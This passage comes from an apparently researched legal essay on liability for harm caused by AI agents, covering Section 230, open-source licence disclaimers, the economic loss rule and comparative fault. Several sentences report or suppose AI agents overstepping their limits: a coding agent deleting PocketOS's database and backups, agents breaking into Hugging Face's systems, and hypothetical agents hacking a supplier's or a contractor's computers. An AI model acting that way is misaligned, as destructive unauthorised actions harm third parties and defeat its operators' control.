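The company's best argument is that it could prevent such attacks only by screening other people's web pages for harmful text, which is a publisher's job. *HomeAway* is a good answer because the court there did not treat checking material that never becomes public as publishing. The company could also have made the agent ask before sending files to a new address, which requires no screening.

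For the stolen files, the provider might argue instead that the agent merely passed on information its customers had provided. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a case about a forwarded email, the Ninth Circuit held that information counts as "provided" only if a reasonable recipient would think the sender meant it for publication online. Customers do not hand over their records for that purpose.

**Buying or deleting.** When an agent signs its user up for an expensive sponsorship or deletes a company's database, the resulting lawsuit is not about published information. The agent acts by sending text, such as a command or an order form, but that does not make its provider a publisher, just as processing bookings did not make rental platforms publishers. The one exception for deletion is when a social network uses an agent to moderate its site and the agent removes a user's post. Removing a post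 is a publisher's decision, which Section 230 normally protects.

### What AI companies have argued

AI companies have used Section 230 less than early commentary predicted. Character Technologies did not raise it in the *Garcia* case, and a lawyer told Fortune (2025) that this suggested companies doubt it would work for chatbots. OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in May 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds. The court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would have taken its output as fact, and that OpenAI had not been negligent.

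OpenAI raised Section 230 in its answer to the suit by Adam Raine's parents, according to NBC News's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* (2025). At a Senate hearing in May 2023, however, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had appeared to distance generative AI companies from broad reliance on the section. But listing a defence in an answer takes little effort, and a defendant that leaves one out may lose the right to use it. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

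Google took a similar approach in a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck. He is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI tools made between August and October 2025, including false reports that women had accused him of sexual assault. Google argued that he had not properly alleged publication, malice or damage. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams rejected all three arguments on 24 July 2026 and let the case continue. The opinion contains no ruling on Section 230.

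Lawsuits over AI-generated sexual images may produce a ruling on whether Section 230 protects AI providers. In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that its chatbot, Grok, had turned their photographs into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026) expects the case to test the law's limits (*US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*). In a separate proposed class action over Grok images, xAI has asked a judge in San José to pause the case while it seeks a transfer to Texas (KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*).

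### What scholars disagree about

Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, has said that a provider keeps its protection only if it did not contribute to creating or developing the content (*Does Section 230 Protect AI*). The law professors Volokh and Bambauer also think Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content (*Can AI Libel You?*). In the Daily Journal, one of Starbuck's lawyers writes that the argument that chatbots only "remix" other people's writing should fail whenever the victim can prove that the false claim did not exist anywhere until the chatbot made it. The lawyer also cites Volokh's point that human writers rearrange words they have met before. The lawyer has an interest in that conclusion, but the point about invented facts is sound.

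Others think that asking who wrote the words is too simple. Eric Goldman has suggested that the law may come to treat the model and its user as "some kind of co-creators". The law professor Jess Miers finds it hard to justify liability when a company has built reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately bypasses them. She expects generative AI to eventually need a new kind of immunity, according to Reason. This is a better argument for a new statute than for a broad reading of Section 230, because its definition of a content provider already covers people who are responsible only "in part". The argument also has little bearing on agents that cause harm when no user has tried to defeat a safeguard.

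### Free speech is a separate defence

Section 230 protects a company from liability for what others say, while the First Amendment limits liability for a defendant's own speech and, in some cases, protects an audience's right to receive speech. A company that invokes Section 230 for an agent's output and also claims that output as its own speech needs to explain how both can be true. Character Technologies avoided this problem in *Garcia* by relying on its users' First Amendment rights instead of its own.

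In theory, a company that loses either Section 230 or First Amendment protection should gain the other, since content that is not a third party's must be its own. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns that generated output might get neither. It discusses a ruling of 5 August 2026 on a California law that restricts addictive feeds for children. Judge Edward Davila held that the feeds reflected users' speech and interests, so the platforms could not claim them as their own expression. The ruling does not deal with Section 230 or generated text, and it is on appeal. It would help a developer very little, because generated text, unlike a feed of users' posts, may contain no third party's speech.

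Free speech law still matters in defamation cases, because a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the defendant is a company, the victim must show that the people responsible for the statement had that state of mind, which again raises the problem of attributing intentions. Starbuck's answer was to alert people at Google by writing to its lawyers on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Judge Adams thought it possible that the letters had reached people who could have fixed the problem and did nothing. Someone whom an agent defames once, without warning, will have sent no such letters, but a private individual usually has to prove only negligence.

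Seeborg was less willing to accept a plea of ignorance in *Bouck*, where Meta said that software, not a person, had reviewed the advertisements. He said Meta could not claim to have had "no idea what was going on" just because a program had done the first check. Goldman objects on his blog that the judge did not properly consider when a machine can be said to know something. Tushnet adds on her blog that Seeborg's approach penalizes a company for having automated checks instead of none.

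### Google's search summaries in Germany

Courts outside the United States don't apply Section 230, but they face the same question of whose words an AI system produces. In a judgment dated 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Google's system had confused two local publishing companies with disreputable businesses and linked them to scams and subscription traps, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

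German case law had shielded search engines from direct liability for the pages they list. The Munich court held that this protection did not cover AI Overviews, because they generate new content loosely based on their sources, whereas ordinary results list and quote their sources. The Decoder (2026) reports that the court also rejected Google's argument that readers can check the sources. Google was preparing to appeal in June.

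The Munich court and Judge Seeborg separately drew almost the same distinction between passing on text and producing it, but the remedies differ. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the publisher in Munich obtained an interim injunction, which orders Google to stop repeating the claims while the dispute continues. Because of the First Amendment, American courts seldom ban a statement so early, so a victim there would normally have to sue for damages and wait.

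### Bills in Congress

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have stopped online services from using Section 230 as a defence against any claim where the underlying conduct involved their use or provision of generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass the bill by unanimous consent in December 2023, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

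Other senators want to repeal the whole section. Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced the Sunset Section 230 Act in December 2025, which would end the section two years after becoming law. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the present Congress ends in January 2027. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, an overview by the Congressional Research Service, conclude that if the section were repealed, the First Amendment would still prevent some claims over decisions to host or restrict speech, but would probably protect online services less than Section 230 does now.

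Either bill would matter most when an agent accurately repeats what someone else wrote, because that is where the Section 230 defence is strongest. Hawley's wording was broad enough to expose a company to liability for a faithful quotation because generative AI had selected it. That seems hard to justify if a search engine that displayed the same sentence would keep its protection. Neither bill would change much for a victim whose files an agent has deleted, because Section 230 already gives the provider no good defence to that claim.

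## Do open-source licences protect those who release models and agent software?

Section 230 gives a provider little help once its agent has damaged something. Developers who give away models or agent software usually rely instead on the licence that comes with the files. An open-source licence lets anyone copy, change and pass on the software, usually on a few conditions, where copyright law would otherwise forbid it. It also disclaims the authors' liability for harm. Courts have enforced the conditions, but the disclaimer binds at most the people who accepted the licence.

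### What the licences contain

The MIT licence is one of the most common open-source licences, and short enough that an English High Court judge quoted it in full in *Tulip Trading Ltd v Bitcoin Association for BSV* (2022). It lets users do almost anything with the software if they keep the copyright notice and licence text with each copy. The authors supply the software "as is", without any warranty, and disclaim liability for any claim arising from it or its use, whether in contract, tort or otherwise.

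Many downloadable AI models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence. It also disclaims any warranty and leaves users to judge whether the software suits their purpose. It excludes liability for damages, including for negligence, except where the law requires otherwise, and gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples. The exclusion covers only liability to "You", defined as anyone using the permissions the licence grants. A company that builds the software into its own product may promise its customers more, but only on its own behalf.

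Other models come with terms written by their developers. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, prefer the term "open spectrum AI" to "open source AI" because these systems differ so much in how free and public they are. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, even if the developer keeps the training data private. These differences matter much less to a stranger harmed by a model than to its users, because the stranger has not agreed to any of the terms.

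### The cases that made these licences enforceable

In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company copied part of a hobbyist's free software for controlling model trains into a commercial program without following the licence. According to Creative Commons' *Jacobsen v Katzer*, the trial court thought the licence was so broad that breaking its terms could not infringe copyright. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, held instead that the terms were conditions of the permission to copy, so anyone who ignored them was copying without permission.

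*Artifex Software, Inc. v. Hancom, Inc.* (2017), from the federal court for the Northern District of California, concerned Ghostscript, a program that reads PDF files. Artifex offered it either for a fee or free under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which required anyone who distributed a product containing it to publish the product's source code. From 2008 to 2016, Hancom, a South Korean company, sold office software containing Ghostscript without paying the fee or publishing its own source code. In April 2017 the court let Artifex sue for both breach of contract and copyright infringement, as WSGR's *Court Ruling Supports Contractual and Statutory Enforcement of Open Source Software Licenses* (2017) explains. Hancom then argued that breaking a free licence cost Artifex nothing. In September the judge ruled that a jury could use the price of the commercial licence to measure the loss.

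Both cases were about what a copier owes an author. Nobody had been injured by the software, and neither court had to decide whether a disclaimer was valid.

*Artifex* and *Jacobsen* affect disclaimers indirectly, because a disclaimer is easiest to enforce as a contract term. *Artifex* helps developers by treating a free licence as a contract. But the GPL expressly allows people to receive and run a program without accepting the licence, and treats only those who modify it or pass it on as having agreed. A business that only runs GPL agent software could therefore argue that it never accepted the disclaimer. *Jacobsen* is less useful to developers. If a licence is only a permission with conditions, its disclaimer is closer to a notice, which may show that the user knew the risks but does not necessarily remove the right to sue.

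### Whom a disclaimer binds

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model under Apache 2.0. A small software firm downloads it, trains it further on its own support records, connects it to email and a command line, and sells it to a dental practice as an office agent. The practice tells the agent to follow up on a late delivery, and the agent breaks into a supplier's ordering system and erases part of it.

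| Who wants to sue the developer? | Did they accept the model's licence? | Effect of the disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| The software firm | Yes, by modifying the model and passing it on | Probably blocks ordinary claims |
| The dental practice | Perhaps, if it received a copy; probably not if the firm hosts the agent | Doubtful |
| The supplier | No | None as a contract term |

The licence does not take away the supplier's rights, just as a driver's promise to a car's owner not to complain about the brakes does not take away the rights of a pedestrian the driver hits.

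A disclaimer can still matter to someone who never accepted it. In *Tulip Trading*, Mrs Justice Falk treated the MIT disclaimer as relevant to whether the software's developers owed anyone a duty of care, though she did not think its wording clear enough to settle the question. In England, a duty to prevent purely financial loss usually depends on whether the defendant took on responsibility for it, and a disclaimer is evidence that the defendant did not. A disclaimer is much weaker evidence where an agent has damaged property, because the duty not to damage property does not depend on a promise to be responsible.

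Courts also refuse to enforce some disclaimers against people who did accept them. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a girl with developmental disabilities drowned at a city's summer camp after her mother signed a release of liability. California's highest court held that such an agreement generally cannot excuse gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care. Under that rule, a developer that released a model after seeing it attack outside computers in tests might be unable to rely on the licence even against the software firm.

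Consumers have further protection. Under the sales law of most American states, a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumed unfair unless the seller shows otherwise, though a free download may not be a sale of goods. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 bars traders from using a contract or notice to exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by the trader's negligence, but this doesn't apply to a hobbyist acting outside any business.

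Some defenders of open-source developers rely less on licence wording than on the idea that people who give something away should not be liable for harm it causes. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) traces this idea to charitable immunity, a rule that once protected charities from suits by people they had injured and that American courts have largely abandoned. Choi accepts that donating code is generous and useful, but argues that the reasons for requiring care still apply. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) similarly rejects the argument that generative AI is lawful or ethical simply because it is open-source.

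### Authors of free code in court

No American court appears to have decided who is liable when a downloaded AI model injures a third party. The nearest cases concern cryptocurrency, where programmers publish code that strangers use to move large sums of money.

In *Risley v. Uniswap*, investors had lost money on "scam tokens" traded on an exchange that runs on smart contracts, programs that carry out trades automatically. They could not identify the tokens' issuers, so they sued the exchange's creator and its chief executive. Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed their federal securities claims. In February 2025 the Second Circuit agreed, saying it "defies logic" to hold someone who drafts a smart contract liable under securities law for a user's misuse of the platform, according to the National Law Review. But the court told Failla to consider the state-law claims.

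She dismissed those too on 2 March 2026, and the investors cannot bring them again. According to Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses 'Scam Token' State Law Claims Against Creators*, she found that general warnings about scams did not show that the defendants knew about these particular frauds, and that "merely creating an environment where fraud could exist" was not assistance. The consumer protection claims failed partly because the defendants had warned investors about scams.

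*Risley* helps developers when criminals use their models for fraud. It is less relevant when an agent breaks into a server while carrying out a legitimate task, because there may be no separate wrongdoer who caused the loss. The investors' final claims also did not include ordinary negligence, so Failla did not decide whether people who publish code owe anyone a duty of care.

The English courts came closer to that question in *Tulip Trading*. A company controlled by the computer scientist Craig Wright said that hackers had taken the private keys, or secret codes, to a large amount of its bitcoin. It sued the developers of four bitcoin networks, arguing that they should write a software patch to restore its access. In 2022 Mrs Justice Falk held that the claim had no realistic prospect of success, because the loss was purely financial and the company was complaining about a failure to act.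 The number of possible claimants was also unlimited, and the developers were a changing group who had never promised to stay. She doubted that they could buy insurance.

But she thought it might be arguable that developers who change software must take reasonable care not to harm its users, for example by compromising a network's security. She added that if the developers really controlled the networks, they might also have some duty to fix bugs that threatened the networks.

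In February 2023 the Court of Appeal allowed the case to continue. Gadhia, Snagg and Wildner (2023), in *English Court of Appeal*, explain that it thought the developers might owe bitcoin owners fiduciary duties, meaning duties of loyalty like those of a trustee. On the facts the court assumed, only the developers could change the code, so the owners had in a sense entrusted them with their property. Harbottle & Lewis' *High Court claim involving claimed Bitcoin creator* notes that the court also left room for duties in tort. These questions never went to trial because Tulip dropped the claim in April 2024, according to Law360's *Craig Wright's Tulip Trading discontinues High Court of England and Wales claim* (2024). The High Court found in a separate case that Wright was not bitcoin's inventor, although he had claimed to be.

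Both English judgments connect continuing responsibility with control. The developer of an open-weight model gives up control over downloaded copies, so a victim would struggle to show that the developer had to monitor or repair them. But Falk distinguished between causing harm and failing to prevent it, and a careless release looks more like causing harm because publishing the model is the developer's own act.

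American negligence law supports the same conclusion. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 case in which Florida's highest court held that a laboratory keeping anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. It would be strange if a developer owed no duty when it gave an equally dangerous model to everyone. The comparison depends on evidence that the particular model is dangerous, and most models are far less dangerous than anthrax.

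### An open model in someone else's agent

The supplier in the dental example could try a product liability claim. The Restatement applies product liability to a defendant "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products". A free release may still be commercial distribution, because the Restatement includes businesses that provide a product to promote its use or some other commercial activity.

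Ramakrishnan's example of a commercial motive is "commoditizing the complement", which means giving away one product to increase demand for another. A company might publish a model to attract customers for the computers that run it. The courts in *Jacobsen* and *Artifex* accepted that giving software away can bring market share, reputation and free improvements, so a company will find it hard to argue that it gained nothing from a release.

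A university or hobbyist could claim to have no commercial purpose more credibly than a company could. The European Union's new product liability rules draw a similar line, exempting free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Ramakrishnan imagines a teenager who downloads a poorly tested model that persuades them to harm themselves. If the developer had no commercial motive, the teenager would almost certainly have to rely on a negligence claim.

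The developer would next blame the software firm, which retrained the model and gave it a command line. That argument is weak when the changes are ordinary, because developers publish parameters partly so that others can adapt them. It is stronger when someone deliberately removes a model's refusals to help with crime. That is a known risk of open release, so it would not automatically excuse the developer, but a court could assign most of the fault to the person who removed the refusals.

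The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, is stricter. A developer would escape liability only by proving that someone else's unforeseeable change caused the harm. A change would not count as unforeseeable if the developer knew or should have known that the release would make it possible. An open-weight developer could hardly ever meet that test, because publishing the parameters makes almost any change possible.

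Open release also limits the precautions a developer can take afterwards. If a hosted model starts attacking servers, its developer can update it or cut off the user. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot withdraw the old one. A jury could therefore reasonably expect more testing before an open release than before a hosted one.

### Proving which model was used

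The supplier can probably find out which model was involved, because it knows that the dental practice's agent entered its system, and a court can order the practice and the software firm to produce their records. Tracing the model is much harder when the attacker is anonymous. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken into its systems until OpenAI recognized them as its own. If a stranger had been running a downloaded model on rented machines, probably nobody would have come forward.

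Even a victim who identifies the model must show that the harm would not have happened without it. The developer will argue that the attacker could have used another model and done the same damage. Courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement to prove causation. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let a woman sue the makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, although she could not tell which company had made the pills. Each company could be liable according to its share of the market. That solution suits AI models badly because the companies in *Sindell* had all made the same drug, whereas models differ in their abilities and safeguards, and nobody knows how many copies of each are in use.

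Ramakrishnan objects that poor traceability rewards the riskier form of release, especially under strict liability. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that criminals would cause $10 million of expected harm with a hosted model and $20 million with the same model after open release. Logs would let victims trace the model in 60 per cent of cases if it is hosted, but in only 10 per cent if it is open.

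| | Hosted release | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $10 million | $20 million |
| Share that victims can trace | 60 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Developer's expected bill under strict liability | $6 million | $2 million |
| Developer's expected bill under negligence, if only the open release was careless | $0 | $2 million |

Under strict liability, the developer saves $4 million by choosing the open release, which does twice as much harm. Under negligence, the developer owes no damages for the careful hosted release, so the open release is more expensive. The negligence result depends on the jury finding the open release careless. If the jury finds both releases reasonable, the developer owes no damages either way. Developers can also charge for access to a hosted model, which gives them another reason to keep it hosted.

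Once a victim has identified an open model, it is easier to prove what is wrong with it. An expert can download the same version and run it repeatedly without the developer's permission or a court order, whereas the supplier of a hosted agent may have changed or retired the version that did the damage.

### The case for protecting open release

People who run a model on their own computers do not have to send private data to its developer, and they can keep using it if the developer raises its prices or closes. Outside researchers can also study the model directly. *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, a study by the Washington think tank R Street, recommends federal guidelines to clarify the law and liability shields that vary with the level of risk. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that reforms based on model safeguards would discourage the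 development of the most capable open models.

The argument that strict liability would keep useful tools off the market is stronger for free releases, because a developer that gives a model away receives even less of the benefit than one that sells it. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it can account for benefits to other people. But those benefits do not excuse a careless developer.

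Volunteers have a stronger claim to protection. A volunteer who maintains a free agent program may have no insurance or lawyer, and the cost of defending even an unsuccessful suit could be ruinous. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields unpaid volunteers for nonprofit organizations from many claims of ordinary negligence, but it does not shield the organizations, and it does not cover programmers whose project belongs to no organization. Legislators could take a similar approach to open-source projects, protecting individual contributors while leaving the organization that decides to publish a model responsible for that decision. Because the most capable models are so expensive to train, well-funded companies rather than volunteers will usually release them.

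Hosts also need separate treatment. A site such as Hugging Face stores models that others upload and may know little about most of them. It could claim Section 230 protection because someone else supplied the files, although no court appears to have decided whether a model's parameters count as third-party information. A cloud company that runs an open model for paying customers is more involved, because it earns money from each use and can stop serving a customer. Lior told Axios that companies that host models may deserve a share of liability when their choices contribute to harm.

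If the model counts as a product, a host could be liable as part of the chain of distribution. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), which concerned a hoverboard that caught fire after an outside seller offered it on Amazon's site, a California appeals court considered three things:

- whether the defendant could press the manufacturer to make the product safer
- whether it might be the only business in the chain that the victim could reach
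- whether it could spread the cost of compensation.

A paid host can spread the cost of liability through its prices, and a large one may be able to press developers for safer models. It may also be the only defendant a victim can reach if the developer is abroad or anonymous. The arguments about cost and reach apply less well to a free repository, though it may still be able to press developers. The Future of Life Institute's bill would nevertheless treat any business that hosts a frontier model as a distributor, which could lead repositories to remove useful models because they cannot test them all. Ordinary negligence suits repositories better because it would let a court consider whether they had ignored a specific warning. Requiring paid hosts to keep usage logs would also help victims find out which model harmed them.

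## What losses can a victim recover, and from whom?

A victim who has traced the model and proved that someone was careless may still recover nothing. Agents mostly damage data and cause financial loss, and tort law protects people against injury and property damage far better than against financial loss. The main obstacle is the economic loss rule, which most American states have adopted, as Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Economic Loss Doctrine Chart* (2018) shows. Product liability and negligence each have their own version.

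### A product that damages only itself

The leading product liability case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc.* (1986). Oil supertankers had defective turbines that cost $1.4 million each. The companies that had chartered the ships sued the turbines' maker for more than $8 million in repairs and lost income. Nobody was hurt, and the turbines damaged only themselves.

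The justices unanimously rejected the claim, reasoning that a business whose equipment breaks has received less than it paid for, which is a problem for contract law to address. Buyer and seller can agree who bears the risk and adjust the price, and the buyer can insure against the loss. The Court also feared a chain of claims, running from the charterers to the companies that subchartered the ships and on to their customers. If product liability went too far, it wrote, contract law "would drown in a sea of tort". The Court decided the case under maritime law but chose an approach similar to the one most courts already followed on land.

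The rule does not cover damage to other property. If a turbine had exploded and destroyed someone's cargo, the cargo's owner could have sued in tort. The database that the coding tool deleted looks more like the cargo than the turbine, because PocketOS had built it for itself and the tool still worked afterwards. The claim therefore depends on whether a court treats a database as property.

### Customers who never came

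Under the negligence version of the rule, strangers who have lost only income cannot recover it even from a careless company. The California Supreme Court's *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) arose from a gas storage site near Los Angeles that leaked for four months. About 15,000 people moved away temporarily, and local businesses, including a day care and a martial arts school, lost customers and sued the gas company for lost income alone.

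The court ruled against them, even though it had to assume that the company had been careless. It reasoned that a gas leak costs so many people money that judges would have no sensible way to decide which of them should recover. Foreseeability does not help judges decide, because a company can foresee financial harm to almost anyone.

The main exception is a "special relationship", in which the defendant was carrying out a transaction intended to benefit the victim. In an earlier case, a landlord hired a contractor to renovate premises that a restaurant rented. The contractor finished late, and the restaurant could sue it for lost business even though the two had no contract.

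The car rental businesses that relied on PocketOS could cite the restaurant case, since PocketOS was using the coding tool to improve software they used. But the restaurant's contractor knew whose premises it was renovating, whereas the maker of a general coding tool does not know whom each customer serves. The rental businesses therefore look more like the shops near the leak.

### Is deleted data property?

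Courts disagree about whether lost data counts as property separate from the product that failed. In the Eighth Circuit's *Transport Corp. of America, Inc. v. International Business Machines Corp.* (1994), a disk drive failed and left a trucking company without its computer system for about 34 hours. The court treated the data on the drive as part of the computer, so the product had damaged only itself. It added that the company backed up its data every night and therefore knew that the drive might fail.

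A Massachusetts judge reached the opposite result on 19 February 2026, according to Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Negligence* (2026). Attackers had deleted all the data that Calvary Design Team kept in cloud storage, and Hinckley Allen's *Co. hit by ransomware attack can sue IT firms for negligence* reports that Calvary paid $4 million to get the data back. Calvary sued its technology consultant and storage provider. The judge let the negligence claims proceed, holding that the complete loss of a company's data was "sufficiently tangible to qualify as property damage".

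The Massachusetts ruling fits agents better because an agent usually erases records that existed before it arrived and that its maker never supplied. The trucking company's data, by contrast, was stored on the component that failed. But the Massachusetts decision came from a trial judge at an early stage of the case, and courts elsewhere need not follow it. The older reasoning might also still help a company that sold the storage, such as PocketOS's host.

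PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that three months of reservations were gone, but two days after the deletion he confirmed that the data had been recovered, according to eDiscovery Today's *Claude AI Agent Deletes* (2026). Getting the data back would reduce PocketOS's damages but would not necessarily change their legal category, because Calvary's loss was also temporary.

Classifying a loss as damage to other property can greatly increase what a victim recovers. The trucking company claimed $473,079, of which $4,565 was for data and replacement media and the rest was for lost income. A victim may be able to recover income lost because of property damage even where it could not recover the same income lost on its own. If the court had treated the $4,565 as damage to other property, it might have let the company claim the other $468,514 too. For this reason, White and Williams' *Economic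 Loss Doctrine Limits Recovery in Illinois Cyberattack Litigation* advises lawyers to look for even a small amount of property damage.

The loss from software downtime is usually financial. A cyberattack on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers, shut down one dealership for an extended period. In 2025 a federal court in Illinois dismissed the negligence claims over the dealership's lost profits and allowed only a contract claim to proceed.

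An owner whose files an agent has read or copied still has the files. In *Zoll Medical v. Barracuda* (2021), a federal judge in Massachusetts dismissed a negligence claim that a company brought after a data breach against a technology vendor with which it had no contract (Freeman Mathis & Gary, 2021). Under these cases, a victim whose database an agent copied may be less able to recover its losses than one whose database the agent deleted.

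**Clean-up costs.** A court could treat rebuilding Hugging Face's machines as property repair, but paying specialists to find out what an intruder read looks more like a data breach expense. The federal hacking statute avoids this problem because it expressly counts the costs of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems as losses, but the victim must still prove intentional access.

The Australian who lost his place in a fitness class suffered no injury or property damage, and neither does a user whose agent signs an expensive, unwanted contract. Negligence law will seldom help either of them unless courts adopt Ramakrishnan's proposed duty to prevent agents from committing serious wrongs.

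The OECD's incident monitor lists the PocketOS deletion under the single heading "Economic/Property" (OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026)), but a court would have to separate economic loss from property damage.

### Splitting a $2 million loss

If the law compensates the loss, a court must divide it among those at fault. Under comparative fault, jurors assign each party a percentage of the fault, and the court reduces the victim's award by the victim's share. Many states deny any award to a victim whose share reaches 50 or 51 per cent. A few, including Maryland, follow the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing.

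States also differ on what each defendant owes. Under several liability, each pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any one of them. A defendant that has paid more than its share can then seek contribution, meaning repayment from the others.

Suppose a payroll company offers its clients an AI agent built by a large developer. A client tells the agent to do whatever it takes to recover an overpayment from a contractor. The agent breaks into the contractor's computers and destroys records, causing a $2 million loss that the court accepts as property damage. The jury assigns 30 per cent of the fault to the developer, which let the agent delete files without approval. It assigns 50 per cent to the payroll company, which ignored an earlier warning, and 20 per cent to the client. The payroll company is insolvent and has no insurance.

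| Rule in the state | Developer finally pays | Client finally pays | Contractor recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $600,000 | $400,000 | $1 million |
| Joint and several liability | $1.2 million | $800,000 | $2 million |
| Joint and several, but only for a defendant at least 51 per cent at fault | $600,000 | $400,000 | $1 million |
| Several liability, with an insolvent party's share divided among the others | $1.2 million | $800,000 | $2 million |

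In the second row, the contractor would probably collect the whole $2 million from the developer, which would then claim $800,000 from the client. This divides the payroll company's share between the other two in proportion to their fault, 30 to 20. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, cite a 1983 California case that used this method. Because one party was insolvent, defendants who were 10 and 40 per cent at fault had to cover 20 and 80 per cent of the damages. If the client in the example has only $100,000, the developer would pay $1.9 million.

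In the third row, the contractor can collect $1 million from a developer that is 50 per cent at fault, but all $2 million from one that is 51 per cent at fault.

The contractor's own conduct can also limit what it recovers. If it had protected its records with a factory-set password and the jury assigned it 10 per cent of the fault, courts in most states would cut its damages to $1.8 million, and a Maryland court would award nothing.

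### Caps and indemnities

The developer and the payroll company will usually have a contract, which the developer normally writes. Two kinds of clause move risk to the payroll company. A cap limits what the developer owes, often to the fees the payroll company paid over the past year, and usually comes with an exclusion of indirect losses such as lost profits. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, and the developer can use one to make the payroll company pay for claims by outsiders.

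If the payroll company were solvent and paid the contractor $2 million, it would want $600,000 back from the developer. Under a contract that capped its liability at $30,000, the developer would argue that it owed no more than that. If the payroll company had given it a broad enough indemnity, the developer would owe nothing and might even recover its legal costs. But in the version of the example where the payroll company is insolvent, it could not pay on that indemnity.

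Neither clause binds the contractor. Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit say in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) that such clauses don't bind consumers or regulators either, and that courts may scrutinize a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent.

Courts have often enforced contract limits on liability against customers who lost data. In *Blaisdell v. Dentrix* (2012), a dentist's patient records disappeared during a software installation, and Utah's highest court enforced the contract's limits against his tort claims (Justia's summary of *Blaisdell v. Dentrix*). In *Mentis Sciences v. Pittsburgh Networks*, New Hampshire's highest court treated the cost of recreating lost engineering data as an indirect loss and enforced the contract's limit on liability (Justia's *Mentis Sciences, Inc. v. Pittsburgh Networks, LLC*). Even Calvary, which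 won on the property question, faces a clause that severely restricts what it can recover from its consultant.

Delta Air Lines's lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike is testing how far a claim of gross negligence can overcome a contract's cap on liability. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed more than 8 million computers in July 2024, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. Delta puts its loss at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike says its contract limits any liability to the single-digit millions (CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*).

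In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims against CrowdStrike for gross negligence and computer trespass, partly because Delta alleged that testing the company's update on one computer would have revealed the error (The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025)). But she applied the economic loss rule, saying that both companies were sophisticated businesses and could have agreed to avoid the rule (Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*). The same argument would apply to a large company that bought an agent on standard terms, but it is much less persuasive against a firm as small as PocketOS.

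### What mock jurors do with the AI's share

Jurors cannot assign fault to an AI agent, because it is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues tested what people do with the blame they would otherwise have given the agent. They recruited 199 Americans online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and had each read two of four scenarios. These involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted business data.

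The participants divided the fault three times:

- among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI system
- again, after learning that the AI system could not legally be at fault
- once more, after learning how fault percentages turn into money, with a calculator showing what each party would pay.

Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check in both scenarios, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Participants gave it some of the fault in 37 per cent of the answers about the data deletion and 10 per cent of those about the weight-loss plan.

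Three participants initially divided responsibility for the leaked manuscript in the same way: 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. They then treated the AI's 15 points differently. The last column shows what the victim would receive for a $100,000 loss under comparative fault.

| What happened to the AI's share | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim's award |
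|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer took all of it | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| All three took some, in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| The victim and user took more than all of it | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

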